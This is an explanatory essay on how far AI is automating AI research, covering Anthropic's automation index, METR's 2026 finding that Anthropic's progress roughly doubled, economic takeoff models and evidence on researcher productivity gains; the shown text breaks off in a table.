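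Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that judgment may improve in the same way as other skills. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he writes that if scaling trends continue, models may become creative enough to replace human researchers at thinking of new research directions. He draws on many benchmarks and acknowledges that each is flawed, but trusts the overall trend. Combining benchmarks cancels out flaws that differ between them, but most AI benchmarks leave out work that is hard to grade, and combining them can't fix that.

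### How much of the work AI does now

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which Epoch AI devised. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
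|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task, under close human direction | More than 90% at this level or above |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution alone | None |

The 26% at AL4 was up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the levels from Slack messages and other internal records, according to its September post.

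The same month, OpenAI also said in a post titled *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It works under human direction, and people still set the priorities. OpenAI's target for a full AI researcher is March 2028.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant to people, with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam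 McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the assessment concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against the idea that a few tasks that still need humans will soon hold back everything else, but outsiders can't examine METR's reasons because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

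### From a share to a date

Anthropic's 26% can't be put directly into Amdahl's law, because the law requires the share of human time that AI saves, and the index doesn't measure that. Suppose AI saves 90% of the human time on work it leads, half on work where it collaborates, and none on the remaining 10%. Research would then go about 2.2 times faster. If AI saves only a fifth of the time on collaborative work, research would go about 1.6 times faster. Both results are compatible with the published shares. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, which would be more useful for estimating the speedup.

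The share can also rise without AI learning to do anything new. Suppose a team has ten tasks and AI leads two of them. Those two now take little effort, so the team adds six more of the same kind. If the index counts each task equally, AI's share rises from 20% to 50%, although people still do the same eight tasks.

Even taken at face value, two data points fit very different forecasts. Starting from 1% in February and 26% in August, the date when AI leads nearly all the work depends on the curve:

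| Curve | When AI leads nearly all the work |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Early 2028 |
| S-shaped curve, reaching 99% | Mid-2027 |
| Exponential | November 2026 |

The exponential curve implies that AI was already leading about three quarters of the work in October 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's description of it as mainly an assistant. The other two curves are harder to rule out. All three dates are for AL4, where a human still supervises. The index has recorded nothing at AL5, so there is no rate to extrapolate.

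Other forecasters expect the last part to go quickly. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's report implies that AI could be improving itself without people in less than a year. Davidson, in a forecast quoted on Astral Codex Ten in 2023, expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. Skeptics might reply that companies automate the easiest tasks first, so the remaining ones should take longer than their share of the work suggests. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that there isn't enough evidence to forecast how automated AI research will develop, and that it may be hard to rule out even an extreme acceleration in advance.

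Skeptics predict that automation will come piece by piece and that it will be slow. The evidence from 2026 fits the first prediction well, since agents took over the engineering while people kept deciding what to try, much as Hanson would expect. The second prediction looks much weaker. Anthropic's index rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months, and even if the index is quite inaccurate, that is not slow by the standards of any job in Scholl and Hanson's data. To defend a forecast of decades, a skeptic now has to argue that research judgment will take far longer to automate than research code did. The two rejected papers are evidence that judgment was still hard to automate in the summer of 2026, but they don't show how long it will stay that way.

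## What automated research would do to the rate of progress

If AI systems could do AI research as well as people, a company could run far more researchers than it could ever hire. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (word fragments) a day, and AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on research that takes a person a day. If that second figure is off by a factor of ten, the equivalent could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million researchers.

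Such a large automated workforce should speed up research at first, but it would also use up the easy ideas sooner. Progress would keep accelerating only if better software increased research effort faster than the remaining ideas got harder to find.

### A model of research

Economists who study innovation have a standard way to describe this race. Let *A* be the level of AI software, so that doubling *A* gives the same results for half the compute, and let *E* be the amount of research effort. Then

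growth rate of *A* = constant × *E*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

The exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

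The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate unless research effort rises. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that steady progress has required more and more research in fields from agriculture to computer chips.

The growth rate stays constant only if effort rises just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. Each doubling of effort then produces λ/β doublings of software efficiency, a ratio called the returns to research, *r*. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.5, so a field that doubles its effort every two years will double its software efficiency three times every four years.

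### When software supplies its own researchers

People have supplied nearly all the effort in the past, so *E* grew only as fast as companies could hire. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. *E* is then proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*<sup>λ − β</sup>

Each improvement speeds up the next one if λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, and progress slows down if *r* is below 1. The table shows how much difference this makes over ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

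| λ − β | Length of each doubling | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.39 | 24% shorter than the last | 15 times as fast | 18 months |
| +0.1 | 7% shorter | Twice as fast | 34 months |
| 0 | The same | Unchanged | 45 months |
| −0.1 | 7% longer | Half as fast | 63 months |

The first row uses estimates from Chan and colleagues, who averaged results from three areas of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

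However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe of any large organization. With the same *r* but a λ of 0.6, progress takes about three years to become ten times as fast. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ.

The equation also can't hold forever, since in the first row it implies that software becomes infinitely good after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, and that economists have mostly checked such models against growth of a few percent a year.

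### How large the returns to research are

The most careful estimates of *r* come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which compares research inputs with improvements in five kinds of software.

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess (the program Stockfish) | 0.825 |
| Computer vision | 90% interval: 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 90% interval: 0.46 to 3.67 |
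| Boolean satisfiability | 90% interval: 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 90% interval: 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the range for Boolean satisfiability lies entirely above 1, and chess, which has the best data, is below 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho also warn against the simplest method, dividing the growth rate of the software by the growth rate of the effort. In chess, this method probably overestimates the returns by a lot.

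Ho and Whitfill later estimated *r* for the three areas of AI research that Chan and colleagues averaged. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area. This undercounts effort if ideas came from neighboring fields, and it biases *r* if those fields grew at a different rate.

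Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude from this kind of evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips. Their paper draws heavily on the work of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

Returns under automation may also differ from past returns. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from an estimate for computer vision and adjusts it in five steps.

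| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers, each with its own easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

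The estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress initially accelerates. It depends more on the adjustments than on the data. The upward adjustments nearly triple the estimate, and the downward ones cut it by more than two thirds. The doubling in the first step is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the final figure would be 0.6, which would reverse the conclusion. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the true value is above or below 1.

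### Experiments need computing power

The calculation so far treats research as pure thought, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. The usual way to include it is to give the two inputs weights that add up to 1. With equal weights,

research effort = √(labor × compute for experiments)

If λ is 1 and compute stays fixed, doubling the rate of software progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

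This formula assumes that labor can always make up for missing compute, although at a worsening rate. People might do so by designing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another, and it equals 1 in this formula. When σ is lower, extra labor soon adds very little.

| Extra labor, with compute fixed | Research effort if σ = 2 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 0.5 |
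|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.3 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 times |

If σ is 0.5, OpenAI's 20 million automated researchers would at most double its research effort. After that, progress would keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find over time, which few people expect.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If a company can easily replace labor with compute, it should respond by buying far more compute per employee. The companies did, and the paper's estimate of σ was 2.58, which would be easily high enough to allow an intelligence explosion.

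Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, counting experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. Those experiments had become more expensive relative to wages as the models grew, yet companies still spent a rising share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't do without large experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor is useless without more experiments.

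The data are too limited to show which result is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which is the quantity that matters most in the second version. The second result also implies, awkwardly, that ideas weren't getting harder to find. If research effort depended only on the number of large experiments, and that number never grew, then effort stayed flat for a decade while algorithms kept improving.

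Interviews suggest that compute matters less than the equal-weights formula implies. AI researchers interviewed for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario thought that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by 40%, whereas the formula predicts 68%. But they were estimating the effect of a cut in compute, and the effect of having a thousand times more colleagues may be quite different.

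More efficient algorithms alone don't solve the problem. They reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but they also let companies train more capable models with the same chips, and an experiment near that new frontier uses as much of the company's compute as before. Learning more from small experiments would help. If researchers could predict how a method would perform at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many tests. Chan and colleagues think better predictions of this kind are plausible but say nobody has the data to settle the question.

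### From labor uplift to overall acceleration

*Labor uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers. *Overall acceleration* is the factor by which progress in AI capabilities speeds up. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that overall acceleration is usually much smaller than labor uplift.

Suppose capabilities start improving twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate. If software used to produce half of the progress, it must now improve three times as fast, because the average of 3 and 1 is 2. If software used to produce two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times, since some of the speed-up may have other causes. She then weights labor and experiment compute equally, so she squares that range to get a required labor uplift of four to nine times.

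If AI quadruples researchers' effective work, software improves twice as fast. With software responsible for half of progress, AI capabilities then improve 1.5 times as fast.

A tenfold uplift is also more than a researcher would usually gain from nine assistants, because ten people rarely do ten times the useful work of one. Cotra compares the uplift to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

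The uplift also has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Suppose a company's software used to improve threefold a year and now improves at twice that rate, with λ and β both equal to 1. The company needs a fourfold uplift at the start. After six months, its software is 1.7 times better than it would have been, which makes the remaining ideas 1.7 times harder to find. The required uplift is then 12-fold, and after a year it is 36-fold. Cotra guesses that several months of doubled progress would require an uplift of about tenfold by the end.

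If the uplift stayed at four times, software's growth rate would gradually return to the old one, though software would remain better than it would have been without AI's help. A large uplift in one year is therefore weak evidence about progress five years later. Whether the uplift is still rising matters more.

### Davidson's models of a takeoff

Davidson has built several models of this feedback, which forecasters call takeoff models. The 2023 model that Crox reran includes chip design, rising investment and research that is only partly automated. Davidson's later model with Houlden leaves these out to study software more closely. It begins when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and holds compute fixed from then on.

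Having 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, multiplies labor by 900 but speeds up software progress far less. With equal weights for labor and compute, the faster thinking multiplies the rate of progress by about 5.5. The additional researchers multiply it by only 2.8, because adding people who work in parallel has diminishing returns (λ = 0.6). Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of researchers imply a speedup of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

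They give about a 60% chance that automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with contributions from both software and compute. By their rough comparison, the takeoff in *AI 2027* is faster than in about 80% of their simulations.

Most of the speedup comes from the initial jump, not from AI improving itself. If every input is at its median, software progress peaks at only about 17% above its pace when automation began, then slows as *r* falls below 1. Three years' worth of AI progress still takes only about ten months, because everything happens roughly eight times as fast from the start. Someone who accepts the eightfold jump but doubts that AI will speed up its own improvement should therefore expect nearly the same progress in the first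 year.

### Training time and other brakes

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. If each generation of AI had to finish training before it could help design the next, even brilliant AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of making models more capable. When Davidson and Houlden required training time to halve each time the pace of progress doubled, their results hardly changed. Companies can also improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch, though nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

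Efficiency must eventually reach a limit, since expert research requires some minimum amount of computation. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away that limit is by comparing AI with people. Like Cotra, they put a human lifetime of learning at about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and they assume that training the first fully automated researchers takes 10<sup>28</sup>. AI training would therefore have to become about 10,000 times more efficient to match human learning, or between 100 and 1 million times given the uncertainty.

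They expect another 4 to 10 factors of ten beyond that, because brains have to learn from limited experience and can't share what they know directly. This brings the total to 6 to 16. They admit that much of this is guesswork. The gains would be far larger than any on record, since the largest historical gain they cite is two factors of ten in three years, for matching GPT-2.

Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI systems can create their own training data in mathematics and programming, where they can check their answers, but in fields such as biology they may have to wait for laboratory results.

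AI may also improve some parts of its own design much faster than others. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call the result a growth spurt in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). If AI can improve only a stage that uses half of the compute, Amdahl's law implies that training can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and Shetty compare such an AI to a robot that helps with an apple harvest in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), because AI agents have so far mostly found the easier improvements, which correspond to the low-hanging fruit.

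Work that only people can do would slow research in a similar way, as the previous section described. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that make AI researchers cheaper to run from those that let them take over new tasks. Making AI researchers cheaper can't by itself remove the tasks that still need people. If people must do 20% of the tasks and each doubling of AI technology cuts that share by a tenth, it will still be about 7% after ten doublings. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and other economists in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes this slowdown. However, there is little evidence about which tasks will be hardest to automate.

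### Why the feedback was "not currently strong enough"

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI's contribution to research had already started a self-sustaining acceleration. By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stopped growing. Their condition is

*r* × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

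A unit of algorithmic progress here is a 2.7-fold (factor of *e*) improvement in efficiency. The paper sets *r* to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. It estimates from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores that a unit of algorithmic progress adds about 6.5 ECI points. The condition then holds if one extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

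Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. To estimate the real effect, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points less and came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9% per point.

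A 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 ECI points, which raises research effort by about 0.6%. If *r* is 1, that extra effort improves algorithms by a further 0.6%, which leads to another gain of about 0.36%, and so on. Each gain is smaller than the last, so the loop can't sustain itself. But the gains add up to about 2.5%, so feedback below the threshold can still more than double the effect of human research.

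The 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely exaggerated and because it covers only labor. If labor and compute have equal weights, quadrupling labor doubles research effort, which works out to about 4% per point.

But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from helping a little to helping a lot. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

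The threshold itself is no more certain.

| Assumption | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% |
| *r* of 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate | 8% |
| *r* of 0.825, as in computer chess | 19% |
The figure of 6.5 points is also uncertain. It comes from how scores rise with training compute, so it assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal gain in compute does. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, in which case the two effects could differ.

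In a METR (2026) note about the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They most need to know how much research improves when AI does. Companies could help by publishing how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. An experiment that gave some teams a better model than others would measure this effect more directly.

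AI could also speed up its own development by earning money. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips to develop still better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their condition but haven't yet estimated it. The revenue loop is slower than the software loop because data centers take years to build, but it relieves the shortage of compute for experiments.

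### When a past rate is a fair guide

AI has improved at a fairly steady rate because the number of researchers and the amount of compute have grown at a fairly steady rate. The past rate is therefore a fair guide to future progress while people do most of the research and those inputs keep growing as before. It can also be a fair guide in the long run if AI gives researchers only a one-time boost. If progress requires large experiments, the past rate may stay roughly right even after full automation, because there will be too little compute for the extra labor to run many more of them.

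The past rate of progress is a poor guide when AI's contribution to research grows with its abilities, even if *r* is below 1. Suppose full automation makes software progress eight times as fast and λ − β is −0.1. The pace then halves with every ten doublings of software, so it takes 30 doublings, a billionfold improvement, to return to the old rate. Extrapolating the old rate because *r* was below 1 would badly underestimate progress over that whole period. For the first few years, how much labor can achieve without more compute matters more than whether *r* is above 1.

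The date of human-level AI also depends on which abilities speed up. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely, at least at first, in abilities such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results. AI could become vastly better at making its own training more efficient and still improve slowly at work that is hard to grade. Some of the new methods might carry over to that work, but if they don't, AI able to do nearly all cognitive work could arrive not much sooner than it would have at the old rate.

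## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues relied almost entirely on staff estimates of how much AI helps AI research, because the companies that could measure it publish few figures. METR had far better data when it assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Other researchers have found much smaller effects, though mostly with older models or different measures.

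### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra, the company would meet it if its capabilities were advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI was a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached that threshold. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about recursive self-improvement, that the company invited METR to look into the claim. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

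METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The Indian Express reports that they also saw results for three unreleased models whose training runs ended between July and October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

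The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also had a lot of evidence that it couldn't publish. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, the team still disagreed after seeing all the evidence. Most of them estimated that progress had sped up overall by a factor of about two, but would not be surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3.

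Ho and colleagues found that progress among leading models nearly doubled in pace around April 2024, one month after METR's baseline begins, so the baseline was not a slow period for the industry. If Anthropic's models followed the same path, the new doubling comes on top of this earlier near-doubling.

### How much the 1.9x depends on the comparison

METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7x that Anthropic had given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document published with a new model). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has yet to release. Zvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that the pace changed only once, in a jump with Claude Mythos. A few points at the end of a series can make a fitted line considerably steeper, and the public can't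 test the models behind these points.

The choice of comparison matters even more. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and was 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure. First, the data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress. In the example above, if scores had really been rising by 13.6 points a year instead of ten, the present 19 points would be an acceleration of only 1.4x. Second, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are a misleading standard and 1.9x could still be right.

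Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leading companies. Suppose the best models in the industry go from 150 points to 165 in a year, while Anthropic's go from 146 to 165. Anthropic has gained 19 points and the frontier 15, but once Anthropic has caught up, it can't gain any more this way. Catching up probably explains part of the acceleration. It is a weaker explanation for the latest months, since Rodriguez describes the three internal models as better than any the public has seen.

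The difference between these figures is fairly large for a forecast of human-level AI. If ten years of progress remain at the old pace, they will take five years at twice that pace and about seven at 1.4 times. Both calculations assume that the index covers the abilities that matter. METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not extend to "messy" ones, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If human-level AI requires messy work, and AI is still improving at such work at the old pace, the wait is still ten years. METR's tests two weeks later give this worry some support, since models did worse at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America.

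The error could also be in the other direction. METR says AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects, and that some growth rates have increased further in recent months. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes differences between its newest models harder to measure.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's use of it has grown steadily, which can explain steady progress but not why progress sped up. Rodriguez says a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. A breakthrough, for example, would raise scores once, and then they should go back to rising at the old rate.

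METR guesses that AI is causing about 80% of the present acceleration, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. This means AI has slightly less than doubled the pace of progress. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast.

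Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold therefore depends on how one reads the policy. Cotra thinks it has, because overall progress has doubled and AI is plausibly responsible. If only AI's contribution counts, the speedup would be somewhat below a factor of two. In a filing before its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The 80% is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, several key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

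McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable safety concern, and he also acknowledged that the information is commercially sensitive. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot tell whether METR's evidence about causes is strong.

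The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which confidently ruled out only training compute as the cause, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR saw Anthropic's headcount and presumably took it into account, but the public can't see how.

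### What Anthropic has said about its own pace

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which also read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in it.

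METR complained that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these measurements, but readers of the public report couldn't tell whether "not yet by a factor of 2" meant something closer to 1.97 or to 1.2.

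According to Zvi, Anthropic gave an estimate of at least 1.5x in September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's figure, because it is a lower limit and equals the bottom of METR's interval for AECI.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026, public version | Below 2x |
| The same report, private version | Just below 2x |
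| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5x |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| METR, AECI with unreleased Anthropic models, October 2026 | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4x |

All six are compatible with METR's overall range of 1.3x to 3x, but they aren't independent confirmations because they all depend on data from the same company.

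### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have multiplied the work of Anthropic's researchers by much more than two. Cotra's model, which weights labor and compute for experiments equally, puts this multiplier at four to nine at first and perhaps ten by now. She suspects that no amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

She calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. The model squares the speed-up in algorithms to get the uplift, so small differences in the overall pace change the uplift a lot. The table shows the uplift needed at the start, before ideas got harder to find, for a range of accelerations that METR considers possible. It assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration.

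| Overall acceleration | Labor uplift if algorithms gave half of past progress | If they gave two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 2.6x | 2.1x |
| 1.4x | 3.2x | 2.6x |
| 1.9x | 7.8x | 5.5x |
| 2x | 9x | 6.3x |
| 3x | 25x | 16x |

The highest value in METR's range for the acceleration is only a little over twice the lowest, but the corresponding labor uplift ranges from about two to 25 times. If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the required uplift would fall to four or five times, near the bottom of Cotra's range of four to nine. The weight given to experiments matters just as much, because a smaller uplift would be enough if labor counted for more than half.

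Cotra points out that the tenfold figure is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. In the same model of AI progress, a 12-fold uplift makes algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast, which raises the overall pace about 2.2 times if algorithms accounted for half of past progress. So the staff's claim conflicts less with METR's estimate than it seems to.

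But the agreement is only weak evidence. Any figure from two to 25 would have fallen within the range, and METR had already counted the staff's reports among the evidence consistent with a doubling. It's also unclear whether the staff were estimating the quantity that Cotra's calculation requires.

### What people mean when they say they are 12 times as productive

Infobae reports that METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. The average had also doubled in a few months, from about six for Claude Mythos 5. Better models may explain some of the increase, but changes in who answered or what they compared themselves with may also have contributed.

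METR (2026) had already objected to similar evidence in a review of Anthropic's February risk report. It wrote that the company's staff survey provided little information about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small size and how Anthropic framed the questions. The surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents.

Between February and April 2026, METR ran a larger survey of 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders, which asked about speed and value separately. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and value is how much more the person's work is worth with it. Suppose a researcher finishes her usual analysis this week and also has AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken nine weeks by hand. She has done ten weeks of work in one, a tenfold increase in speed, but the value of her week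 has barely changed if the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff have been reporting speed. If the same ratio of value to speed applied to them, working 12 times as fast would mean producing roughly six to eight times as much value. The ratio may differ, since the two groups do different work with different models.

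METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both were overstating their gains. It had doubts about two others. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this showed a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The last two had given too little information to judge. The group is tiny and may not include anyone who worked at an AI company, but these results are some reason to doubt claims of tenfold gains.

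METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They know the research showing that people overestimate how much AI helps them, so their estimates may be more accurate. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

### Experiments on software developers

Respondents to the survey thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR got a very different result when it tested developers' speed between February and June 2025. It had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks they planned to do, and it randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI was saving them roughly a fifth of their time, so they misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points.

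The experiment is some of the best evidence that people overestimate their gains from AI. But it is poor evidence about Anthropic in October 2026, because it used models from more than a year earlier and studied people working on their own open-source projects.

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first.

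| Group | Effect of AI on time per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
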